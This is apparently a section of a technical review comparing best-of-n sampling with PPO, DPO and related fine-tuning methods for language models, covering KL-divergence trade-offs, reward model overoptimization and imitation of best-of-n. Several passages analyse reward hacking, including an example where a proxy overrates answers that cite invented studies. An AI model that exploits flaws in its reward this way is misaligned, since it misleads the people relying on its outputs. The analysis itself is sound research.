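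The researchers then optimized against the proxies in two ways. For best-of-n, they ranked answers by proxy reward and increased n. For PPO, they trained the policy on the proxy reward and recorded its scores during training, so each point on a PPO curve shows the policy partway through training. They used a KL penalty in only one set of PPO runs.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

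best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d).

The positive numbers α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, α sets the initial gain and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. Best-of-n's gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at 4 nats, or n = 147, and the whole gain would be gone at 16 nats. PPO's gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, so it declines more gradually.

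These formulas are fits to data, with no derivation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula cannot be right very close to the base model, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

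Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards with both methods. For PPO, the same α fitted proxies of every size, and only β changed. Gold reward therefore rises equally fast at first with a small proxy or a large one, but the small proxy's errors limit it sooner.

### What the two methods do with their KL divergence

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward rose and later fell at far higher KL divergences with PPO than with best-of-n, so they had to plot the two methods on different horizontal scales. Best-of-n's divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, while PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

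The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of against KL divergence. PPO at first needed a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimization across methods, although it works well within one method.

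They also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A penalty raised the proxy reward that PPO reached at a given KL divergence. It did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence, and it affected the gold reward in a similar way to stopping training early. They warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings, most of which they left at their defaults.

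The bound on how far best-of-n falls short of the best possible win rate applies to the reward that ranks the samples, which here is the proxy. PPO without a KL penalty is a weak baseline on that reward, because nothing in its objective discourages drift from the base model. The runs with a penalty came closer to the frontier for the proxy, but their gold reward did not improve. This suggests that getting closer to the proxy's frontier may help little when the proxy is flawed.

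### A comparison with an exact reward

Errors in the reward model complicate most comparisons. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) avoided these errors in one experiment by using the length of a reply as the reward. They used a small Google model, PaLM 2-XXS, and prompts from Reddit conversations. For PPO, DPO and IPO, they trained the model several times with different penalties and learning rates. For DPO and IPO, they trained it on fresh pairs of its own answers, ranked by reward.

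Best-of-n produced longer replies than PPO, DPO and IPO at the same KL divergence. The design favored best-of-n in one way, because the trained policies learned from the logarithm of the length while the plot shows average length. Best-of-n returns the longest reply on either scale, but a policy that is optimal for the logarithm is not quite optimal for the average.

In a second experiment, the reward model was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and agreed with 71 percent of the judgments in a test set. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, then compared each method's replies with the base model's. Best-of-n again had the highest win rates for its KL divergence, well above PPO and IPO. But the theoretical frontier does not apply to these win rates, because they are based on PaLM 2-L's judgments and not on the reward that ranked the replies. A method that is very close to the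 frontier for the reward model can still have low win rates here if it exploits that model's mistakes. A third experiment, on summaries, compared best-of-n with IPO but not with PPO.

Only one method matched best-of-n on length, and Mudgal and colleagues proposed it themselves. It generates an answer in blocks of up to 32 tokens. For each block, it draws several continuations from the base model and keeps the one that a second network predicts will lead to the highest reward. With 6 continuations per block, its replies were about as long as those of best-of-50, at a similar KL divergence. On helpfulness, it beat the trained policies but did not match best-of-n.

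Mudgal and colleagues use a theorem by Yang and colleagues to explain best-of-n's lead over PPO. The theorem states that best-of-n approaches the optimal policy as answers get longer. This could explain why PPO was not far ahead, but not why it was behind, since PPO is trained to approximate that same policy.

### Comparisons without a shared KL axis

Two other experiments compare the methods' final results but not their win rates at a given KL divergence. In the WebGPT experiment, people preferred best-of-64 to the starting model 68 percent of the time and PPO to the starting model 58 percent of the time, but Nakano and colleagues reported no KL divergences. Best-of-64's KL divergence from the starting model can be at most 3.18 nats, while PPO's could have any value.

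They suggested several reasons for best-of-64's lead, without testing them. It had 64 attempts at each question, and because the model was browsing the web, it could visit many more sites and judge afterwards which had been useful. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from the starting model and best-of-n, so it may have been harder for best-of-n to exploit than for PPO. PPO also requires careful tuning. The starting model was sensitive to tuning as well, and adjusting its training time and sampling temperature removed much of the advantage PPO had first seemed to have over it.

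In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested best-of-n and PPO on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue. They trained a separate PPO policy for each of several penalty strengths, running each for 20,000 steps, when it had roughly converged. They then scored the results with a reward model larger than any of the proxy reward models used for optimization. The table gives the average scores when a single proxy guided the optimization, using the highest-scoring penalty strength for PPO.

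| Size of proxy | Summaries, best-of-64 | Summaries, best PPO run | Dialogue, best-of-32 | Dialogue, best PPO run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.24 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 1.43 |
| 770 million | 0.28 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 1.83 |
| 3 billion | 0.59 | 1.73 | 0.81 | 2.32 |

PPO scored higher in five of the six cases, often by a wide margin. Choosing the penalty after seeing the scores inflates PPO's results somewhat, but not enough to explain differences this large. PPO scored higher mainly because it moved much further from the reference model. Best-of-32 cannot exceed a KL divergence of 2.50 nats, and Eisenstein and colleagues report much higher values for PPO.

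This is compatible with best-of-n being almost optimal at its own KL divergence. Each additional nat multiplies the required n by about 2.7, so a drift of 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws per prompt and a drift of 20 nats takes 1.3 billion. PPO does the computation for its drift once, during training. When the proxy is good enough to be worth optimizing that far, as the larger ones were here, PPO can reach scores that best-of-n could match only with an impractical number of draws.

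With the smallest proxy, however, drifting further did harm, and best-of-n did better because it could not drift as far. On summaries, the PPO policy with the weakest penalty scored −1.78, far below best-of-64's −0.24.

### Are the KL divergences comparable?

Researchers usually calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n rather than measure it. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound when answers repeat or rewards tie, so it can overstate the divergence and make best-of-n look less efficient than it is. The error is negligible when answers are long and the reward model rarely gives two answers the same score.

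The formula's overestimate of the KL divergence could matter in the experiment on reply length, because lengths are whole numbers and short replies often tie. If there were 20 equally likely lengths, the true divergence of best-of-50 would be 2.70 nats, while the formula gives 2.93. Best-of-n was ahead of PPO in that experiment even with the overestimate, so correcting it would only increase the lead.

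There is no formula for PPO's KL divergence, so researchers estimate it by sampling answers from the trained policy and averaging the logarithm of each answer's density ratio. This estimate is correct on average but noisy. For an optimal policy with normally distributed rewards and a true divergence of 5 nats, the logarithms have a standard deviation of 3.2 nats, so an average over 100 answers would typically be off by about 0.3 nats.

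This noise favors neither method, unless the policy occasionally writes something that the base model would almost never write. Suppose that one answer in 100 is e¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely under the policy as under the base model. The true divergence is about 10 nats, but a sample of 100 answers has a 37 percent chance of containing none of these, which would put the estimate close to zero. Most samples of that size would give an estimate that is either far too low or too high.

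Some researchers avoid noisy and sometimes negative estimates by averaging half the square of the logarithm instead. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) did this for PPO in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, when they repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with openly available models. This average is close to the KL divergence when the policy has barely moved, but far too large when the policy has moved a lot. With normally distributed rewards, the estimate for an optimal policy with a divergence of D nats would be D + D²/2, which is about 44 when D is 8.4.

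Coste and colleagues' best-of-n curves end at n = 12,500, where the formula gives a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Most of their PPO runs stayed below 150 on the squared measure. They point out that the two scales differ, and reading both numbers as nats would make PPO seem to have drifted up to 18 times as far. If they computed the logarithms for whole answers, a value of 150 means a KL divergence of at most √300, or 17.3 nats, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. That limit is about twice the best-of-n figure, but it would not hold if they added up estimates for individual tokens.

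Sampling settings can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues sampled each token only from the most likely tokens that together had at least 90 percent of the probability. This makes each remaining token at most 1/0.9 times as likely as under the unrestricted model, which adds at most 0.105 nats of KL divergence per token, or about 5 nats over 50 tokens. The best-of-n formula omits this difference because it measures KL divergence from the restricted model. PPO training did not use this restriction. A fair comparison has to measure both methods from the same starting distribution.

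Of these experiments, the one on reply length gives the clearest evidence that PPO really is less efficient than best-of-n. Its reward was exact, its PPO estimates used the ordinary average of logarithms, and the known error in the formula made best-of-n look less efficient than it was.

### Why PPO can fall below the frontier

A perfectly trained PPO policy would have the highest possible average reward for its KL divergence. Best-of-n usually falls short of that maximum, so when PPO has a lower average reward than best-of-n at the same KL divergence, it is further below the maximum than it is below best-of-n.

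PPO maximizes the average raw reward rather than the average quantile, so even perfect training would leave its win rate below the frontier. With normally distributed rewards, the ideal PPO policy's win rate is 2.5 percentage points below that of best-of-8 at the same KL divergence. The gap grows if rewards vary more on some prompts than on others. If the standard deviation is 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half, most of the ideal PPO policy's KL divergence comes from the second half. The policy wins 69 percent of comparisons on the first half and 93 percent on the second. Its average is 80.9 percent, eight percentage points below best-of-8 at the same average divergence.

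This follows mathematically from the objective, but the size of the effect in real systems depends on how rewards are distributed. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Mudgal and colleagues trained the same policy once on raw rewards and once on quantiles, which would show how much of PPO's shortfall in win rate comes from using raw rewards. Using raw rewards also cannot explain a shortfall in the average of the reward that PPO was trained on.

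**Imperfect optimization.** Gao and colleagues' runs with a KL penalty give direct evidence of imperfect optimization. Changing only the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, so the runs without one must have been below the frontier for the proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues raise a related objection to reading a curve off a single training run. A policy may reach a given KL divergence before it has found the best reward available there, and longer training at a suitable penalty could find a better policy with the same divergence. They were criticizing Coste and colleagues' curves, but the objection applies equally to Gao and colleagues'. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy to convergence, which removes the problem only if the training finds the optimum.

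PPO changes the weights of a network, and each change affects many answers. Some of these changes alter wording or format without altering the reward, but Gao and colleagues note that they still add to the KL divergence. Even an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over 300 tokens, about as much as best-of-54, and all of it could come from choices between equally good phrases. Best-of-n does not add KL divergence in this way, provided that it breaks ties at random.

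In Gao and colleagues' runs, PPO's KL divergence from the base model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This is evidence against random noise in the training updates as the main source of such drift. Near the base model, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so it would grow in proportion to the number of steps if the policy wandered at random, and with the square of that number if the policy kept moving in the same direction. Movement in that direction could still include many changes that do not affect the reward.

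Researchers could directly measure how much of a PPO policy's KL divergence from the base model affects its win rate. They would find the reward quantile of each PPO answer among a large set of answers from the base model, then compute the KL divergence between the distribution of those quantiles and a uniform distribution. By the chain rule, the remaining divergence comes from choices among answers with the same reward. If the total divergence were 10 nats and the quantiles accounted for 3, the other 7 would not affect the win rate.

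**Limited parameters.** It may be that no network of the given size can represent the optimal policy. The evidence for this is weak. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward hardly changed. If capacity were the main limit, the larger policy should have needed noticeably less divergence to reach that peak. But the experiment covered only two sizes and wasn't designed to measure the distance to the frontier.

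Mudgal and colleagues' results on reply length support the same conclusion. They used a second small network to adjust the frozen base model's token probabilities, and this gave a better trade-off than PPO. Networks of this size can therefore get closer to the frontier than they did with PPO, although two networks together have more parameters than one. On helpfulness, this token-by-token method was hardly better than the trained policies.

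### Newer reinforcement learning methods

Most of the comparisons above used small models and standard PPO, but later work has changed the algorithm, the task and sometimes how KL divergence is treated. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) replaced PPO's update rule with one based on the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on summaries and dialogue at many penalty strengths, and plotted each policy's final reward against its KL divergence. The two algorithms gave very similar curves. Neither curve rose steadily, and the researchers attributed most of the differences to noise.

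A better-founded treatment of the KL penalty therefore did not visibly bring the policies closer to the frontier, though noise could have hidden an improvement of a few percent. A language model judge still preferred the new method's answers to PPO's at every penalty strength, on 32 prompts per task. Two policies can thus differ in quality even when they have about the same reward and KL divergence. The plots have no best-of-n curve, so they don't show how far either algorithm was from the best possible trade-off.

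Some researchers have dropped the KL penalty when training models to solve mathematics problems. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) compared training with and without it. Training without the penalty generally led to higher rewards and higher accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problems. The only exception was the 3-billion-parameter model, which did worse on unfamiliar problems. If drifting from the original model does so little harm, a method's efficiency in KL divergence matters less than its accuracy and the compute it needs.

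Neither study included best-of-n, so it is unclear how far PPO's inefficiency carries over to current methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which judges each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. The mathematics study does report the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, which is also the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect checker. For the 3-billion-parameter model, training without the penalty was clearly better at small k, but the advantage shrank as k grew.

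## How does best-of-n compare with direct preference optimization in experiments?

DPO usually reaches a higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, but best-of-n has done better than DPO when researchers plotted them on the same axes, as in Mudgal and colleagues' experiment on reply length. Models trained to imitate best-of-n can come closer to its performance than DPO does. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and often from the team that proposed the winning method.

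### DPO against PPO

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, they tested it on movie reviews. The model had to continue the first few tokens of a review in a positive tone, and the true reward was the probability a sentiment classifier gave to the text being positive. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, drew four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier's scores to form six preference pairs per opening. They then did 22 training runs, using DPO, PPO and two simpler methods at various settings, and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps.

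DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence. It beat even PPO runs that used the classifier's own scores, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain PPO's lower reward. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extended DPO to other divergences and also found it more efficient than PPO-based methods.

Outperforming PPO does not mean DPO is on the frontier, because PPO can be far below it. Suppose at least one in 20 of the base model's continuations of each opening is clearly positive. A policy that returned only those would have a reward close to 1 and a KL divergence of at most log 20, or 3.0 nats. The PPO runs had target divergences of 3 to 12 nats. The frontier would be almost flat over that range, and a PPO policy with a visibly lower reward than DPO's would be well below it. The plot had no best-of-n curve, so it is unclear how close DPO came to the frontier.

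A year later, *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* included best-of-n in a very similar experiment, with another GPT-2 model that wrote movie reviews. Best-of-n was the most effective method for raising win rate and reward while staying close to the original model, ahead of DPO and PPO.

### Best-of-n as a baseline on human preferences

The 2023 DPO paper included best-of-n in two experiments with human preference data, but did not report KL divergences for them. In the first, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless dialogues. GPT-4 compared the trained model's replies with the replies people had preferred, and DPO did as well as best-of-128 or better. The second used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts and summaries. DPO's summaries won about 61 percent of comparisons with human-written ones, against 57 percent for PPO, and DPO's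 highest win rate also exceeded that of best-of-n.

These results don't contradict the theorem about best-of-n, which covers only the win rate over the base model, measured by the reward used to rank the samples. In these experiments, GPT-4 was the judge, and the opponents were human-written or human-preferred answers. Best-of-n stopped improving after roughly 64 to 128 samples, although its win rate over the base model under its own reward model would have kept rising.

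The two methods probably drifted by different amounts too. DPO achieved its 61 percent at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token and so produces a single summary for each post. The KL divergence from the base model is then the negative logarithm of that summary's probability under the base model. If the base model gave each token of a 30-token summary a probability of 0.7, the divergence would be 10.7 nats. Best-of-128 can diverge by at most 3.86 nats from the distribution it samples.

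### DPO also overoptimizes

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO is prone to overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a different loss function. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the data set.

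As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The win rates fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO, d(α − β log d), where β is a fitted constant and d is the square root of the KL divergence. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their formula for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the data don't show that DPO's decline follows the PPO formula rather than the best-of-n one.

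Longer answers were one possible cause of the decline, because DPO tends to amplify a preference for length in its data. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the 2.8-billion-parameter runs with a penalty on length. The penalty shifted the curve but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. At low KL divergences, the penalized models did worse than the ordinary ones. DPO can evidently exploit other features besides length.

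### Gui and colleagues' experiment

Gui and colleagues made the most direct comparison of DPO with best-of-n. They used Pythia-2.8B on the same two tasks, with about 107,000 training dialogues and 93,000 summary pairs. They treated an off-the-shelf reward model as the ground truth, using it to relabel all the human preferences, rank the samples for best-of-n, and judge the final answers against the base model's.

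Using a single reward makes the experiment a fair test of the frontier, but it limits what the experiment can show about quality. A method can raise its win rate by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, and people might rank the methods differently.

Gui and colleagues started with a Pythia model fine-tuned on the preferred answers. For each prompt, they drew eight answers from it and kept the best and the worst. They trained models with DPO and IPO on both the original pairs and these best-and-worst pairs, using several values of β for each combination. They also used their own method, BoNBoN, to train a model to reproduce best-of-8 in a single draw.

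For continuous rewards, best-of-8 should win 88.9 percent of comparisons at a KL divergence of 1.20 nats. The BoNBoN model won about 85 percent on dialogue, which requires at least 0.90 nats. DPO and IPO could also reach about 85 percent, but only by drifting much further from the base model. At comparable win rates, some of their models wrote answers nearly twice as long as the base model's. BoNBoN had the best trade-off between win rate and drift among the trained models on both tasks, whether drift was measured by estimated KL divergence or average length.

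Best-of-8 partly limits such changes in length, which the KL estimates barely reflected. It can make an answer at most eight times as likely as the base model does, whereas DPO has no such cap. If 1 percent of the base model's replies are longer than 300 words, at most 8 percent of best-of-8's are.

The paper's sample answers show the drift less reliably than the averages do. When asked to list dirty words, the BoNBoN model declined in one sentence, while the DPO and IPO models wrote three sentences each. But when asked for Valentine's Day pranks, the base model replied with a short question, while the BoNBoN model wrote a paragraph of romantic suggestions.

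DPO's disadvantage may also be smaller in the far larger models now in use. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues saw less overoptimization at 6.9 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and Gui and colleagues tested only one model size.

### Why DPO falls short

DPO shares some of PPO's problems, such as imperfect optimization, but it also has several of its own.

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers, often written by a different model. A similar but separately trained model wrote the answers in the TL;DR preference data, and an unknown model wrote those in the Anthropic dialogues. A win rate against the base model depends on ranking the base model's own answers, and a fixed data set may contain few answers like them. Rafailov and colleagues tried to reduce this mismatch by first fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

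Gui and colleagues found that training on the base model's best and worst answers worked substantially better than training on the original pairs. But the new pairs came from the base model and were also further apart in quality, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. The best and worst of eight answers differ by 0.78 in reward quantile on average, compared with 0.33 for two random answers.

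In Gui and colleagues' experiment, as in the one on movie reviews, the label always favored the answer with the higher score. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had pointed out that DPO has no finite optimum at any β in that case. The final KL divergence therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β, and the policy may not stop near the frontier.

DPO can make both the preferred and the rejected answer less likely, because its loss depends only on how their density ratios compare. Ratios of 10 and 0.2 give the same loss as ratios of 0.5 and 0.01, although the preferred answer is more likely than under the reference model in the first case and less likely in the second. If both answers become less likely, the lost probability has to go to answers outside the data.

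Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal example with three possible answers. The data contain two comparisons between the first and second answers, with each winning once, and none involving the third. If the base model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, it already minimises the DPO loss, but so does a policy with probabilities of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99. That policy has a KL divergence of 2.2 nats from the base model and puts almost all its probability on an answer that nobody has evaluated. In a larger toy problem with a small neural network, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

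Some fall in the probability of training answers is normal, though. If a model reproduced best-of-8 perfectly, the log-probability of an answer with quantile u would change by log 8 + 7 log u.

| Training pair, both answers from the base model | Average change for the better answer | Average change for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | −1.42 | −8.42 |
| Best and worst of eight | +1.20 | −16.95 |

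With random pairs, even the better answer becomes less likely on average, because most winners of a two-way comparison are not good enough to become more likely under best-of-8. Likewise, in the 2024 experiments, win rates rose at first as the preferred answers became less likely, and fell only later, so a falling probability alone is a poor warning sign. Neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate among models of the same size.

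### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

If a model could reproduce best-of-n in one draw, it would have the same win rate and KL divergence without the computation needed for n samples. Best-of-n also has to finish every candidate before choosing one, so a voice assistant that uses it cannot start speaking while it generates. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) gives this delay as a reason for training a dialogue model on its own best and worst candidates instead.

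The simplest approach is supervised fine-tuning on the answers that best-of-n selects. In theory this converges to best-of-n, but Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvement over the base model, probably because the training signal is weak. Perfect imitation of best-of-8 would lower the loss by its KL divergence from the base model, which is 1.20 nats per answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, that is 0.012 nats per token, which is easily lost among the other things a model can learn from a text.

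BoNBoN adds a second part to the loss, which uses the worst answer as well. Under best-of-n, the log density ratio of the best of n answers exceeds that of the worst by an average of

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

For n = 8 this is 18.15, the difference between +1.20 and −16.95 in the table. The second part of the loss is the squared difference between the model's own gap and 18.15. This is the IPO loss with a particular value of β, so β does not need tuning. When Gui and colleagues tried values five times larger and five times smaller, either the win rate dropped substantially or the answers changed more in length.

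The gap alone doesn't determine the two probabilities. A model could also reach 18.15 by lowering the log-probability of the best answer by 5 and that of the worst by 23.15. Gui and colleagues saw this kind of behavior when they used only the second part, and the probability tended to go to very long answers. Keeping the best answers likely prevents this, and that is the role of the supervised part, which they weighted at 0.005 so that the two parts would contribute about equally.

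Gui and colleagues describe best-of-n as the ideal solution of both parts of the combined loss, but this is true only of the supervised part. In the second part, the gap under best-of-8 equals 18.15 only on average. It varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 8.6, which gives an average squared error of 74. A different policy could choose at random among the top half of the base model's answers and make every answer in the bottom half e^18.15 times rarer. Its gap would be 18.15 whenever the best and worst answers fall on opposite sides of the median, which happens 99.2 percent of the time. Its average squared error would be 2.6, but its win rate would be only 75 percent. Training on a limited data set may never get near that policy, and the combined loss did work well in practice.

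### How close do other imitations come?

Sessa and colleagues directly measured how far a trained model was from best-of-n. Their method, BOND, trains the model to minimize a weighted sum of the KL divergences between the model and best-of-n in both directions. They tested it on news summaries with T5, a Google language model, and estimated both divergences every 500 training steps.

Minimizing only the divergence of best-of-n from the model, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the selected answers, again worked less well and gave lower reward quantiles. Weighting the two divergences equally kept both low and gave quantiles as high as minimizing only the divergence of the model from best-of-n did. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* also found that supervised fine-tuning gave a poor trade-off, so three teams agree on this.

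If a policy has the same drift as best-of-n and a KL divergence of ε from it, its average log quantile is lower by ε/(n − 1). For best-of-8, the average log quantile is −0.125, equivalent to about the 88th percentile. A policy with the same drift but one nat away from best-of-8 would have an average of −0.268, or about the 76th percentile. A policy that imitates best-of-8 therefore has to be within a small fraction of a nat of it to keep most of its advantage.

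*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* uses PPO to minimize only the divergence of the model from best-of-n. In effect, this replaces the raw reward with n − 1 times the log quantile, which is estimated by comparing each answer with samples from the base model. The earlier studies of PPO did not train the same model on both raw rewards and ranks, and this experiment is close to that comparison.

On movie reviews, the rank-based version, variational best-of-n, came closest to best-of-n. The researchers plotted the trained models against KL divergence in two ways and counted which were on the Pareto front, meaning that no other trained model was better on both axes. In each plot, half of the models on the front were trained with variational best-of-n. DPO accounted for 42 percent in one plot and 10 percent in the other, and PPO for 4 percent and 33 percent, respectively. These shares depend partly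 on how many runs each method had and how well the researchers tuned them, and the PPO baseline used a software library's default settings.

BoNBoN supplied only 4 and 7 percent, although it had clearly won in Gui and colleagues' experiment. The tasks and settings differed, so the results don't strictly conflict. But each team found its own method best, and a neutral comparison with equal tuning would be more convincing than either result.

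Imitation can also reach values of n that would be impractical to sample when the model is used. Taking the best of n answers from a best-of-n policy is the same as taking the best of n² from the original model. Sessa and colleagues therefore train the model to imitate best-of-2 of itself, then repeat the process from the improved model. Five rounds would give best-of-32 if each imitation were perfect, but in practice each round is imperfect and its errors carry over to the next. On Google's Gemma models, a version of this method had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning.

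Recent results from control tasks suggest that one draw is not always enough. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) compares best-of-n, in which an agent samples several actions and takes the one that a learned value function scores highest, with a policy that learns from the same value function but produces a single action. On one task, the single-action policy eventually matched best-of-n's 96 percent success rate but learned more slowly. On a second, no setting of the single-action policy worked, while best-of-n reached 91 percent. On a third, the single-action policy peaked at about 30 percent and then declined, while best-of-n reached 40 percent. Best-of-n has the advantage of considering only actions that resemble the training data.

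*FASTER* (2026) likewise found that a policy trained to imitate best-of-n selection did substantially worse than the paper's proposed sampling method. It attributes the problem to the value function, which keeps changing during training and so keeps changing what the policy is trained to imitate. This explanation would not apply to a language model trained against a fixed reward model, so the results from control tasks are only weak evidence about language models.

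For rewards between 0 and 1, *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds how far a single answer from a model trained with its method can fall short of best-of-n from the policy that wrote the training answers. The bound shrinks as the training loss falls, down to a level that depends on the strength of the KL penalty. For DPO, by contrast, the loss did not predict performance in the 2024 experiments.

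Another option is to keep best-of-n and train the model to supply better candidates. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as an alternative to repeated imitation. Because only one of the n candidates has to be good, a model trained this way learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, and to vary them more as n grows. When sampled only once, it may therefore give worse answers than a model trained to answer in one draw.

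## What happens when the reward model is wrong?

Best-of-n is nearly optimal only when the win rate is measured by the same reward that ranks the samples, which is usually a learned proxy. If the proxy overrates some bad answers, best-of-n selects them more often as n grows. The proxy win rate then keeps rising towards 100 percent, while the win rate by the gold reward can peak and then fall below 50 percent, the base model's win rate against itself. Whether another way of choosing among the samples would do better depends on how one measures the proxy's errors and what one wants from the answers.

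### Why the top-scoring answer tends to be overrated

Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of the top-scoring answer's lead over a typical answer is then error. Khalaf and colleagues call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Judged by true quality, best-of-8 still beats the base model in about 78 percent of comparisons and best-of-64 in about 90 percent, compared with 88.9 and 98.5 percent when judged by the proxy.

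Errors do more damage when they are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose 2 percent of a model's answers cite invented studies, and these answers are all equally bad and worse than the rest. The reward model ranks them above all the others because they look well researched, but it ranks the other 98 percent perfectly. Best-of-n avoids choosing a bad answer only if none of its n draws is bad, which happens with probability 0.98ⁿ.

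| n | Proxy win rate | Answers with invented studies | Gold win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 4.0% | 64.7% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 13.2% | 76.3% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 27.6% | 68.5% |
| 32 | 97.0% | 47.6% | 51.3% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 72.6% | 27.8% |

This reward model orders 96 percent of random pairs correctly, yet best-of-64 is far worse than the base model. Accuracy on random pairs is a poor measure of the reward model's accuracy in the top 1 percent of scores, where almost half of best-of-64's answers come from.

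To describe errors in general, let h(u) be the average gold reward of the base model's answers with proxy quantile u. Best-of-n's average gold reward is then

∫ h(u) · n u^(n−1) du, integrating from 0 to 1.

If we use the gold quantile as the gold reward, this is the gold win rate. The shape of h also matters for the exponential tilt. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* shows that the gold reward rises along the tilt only while h and the proxy score are positively correlated among the tilted policy's answers. Two proxies that correlate equally with the gold reward overall can therefore produce quite different curves.

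### Does the gold reward turn only once?

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the expected gold reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. They assume that the gold reward is bounded and the proxy rewards are uniform, which is true of proxy quantiles. Their theorem covers any family of policies with one adjustable parameter that meets two conditions:

- For any two settings of the parameter, the density at the higher setting divided by the density at the lower one must increase with u.
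- The derivative of the log density with respect to the parameter must also increase with u.

For best-of-n, the ratio is (n₂/n₁) · u^(n₂−n₁), where n₂ > n₁, and the derivative is 1/n + log u. Both conditions therefore hold. They also hold for Best-of-Poisson.

However, the theorem is false for some bounded gold rewards. Suppose the gold reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy reward and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. The expected gold reward is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

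A weaker version does hold. Integrating by parts, the derivative of the expected gold reward with respect to n is

∫ h′(u) · (−log u) · uⁿ du.

Since −log u is positive, the fixed function h′(u) · (−log u) changes sign only where h′ does. By the result about fixed functions, the expected gold reward changes direction no more often than h does. In the example of the invented studies, h rises and then drops, so the expected gold reward has a single peak.

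If h changes direction at most once, the expected gold reward can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking. When h peaks at a low quantile, even best-of-2 may be worse than the base model.

HedgeTune, the method they propose for choosing n, looks for the turning point. It needs a set of answers with both proxy and gold scores, for example from a judge too expensive for everyday use. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles, estimates h, and solves

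∫ h(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

which sets the derivative with respect to n to zero. For the invented studies the solution is 6.5, which rounds to 7, the best whole number. If h turns several times, the equation can have several solutions, and some of them may be minima. A developer can avoid this trap by computing the expected gold reward at every n under consideration, which takes no further data.

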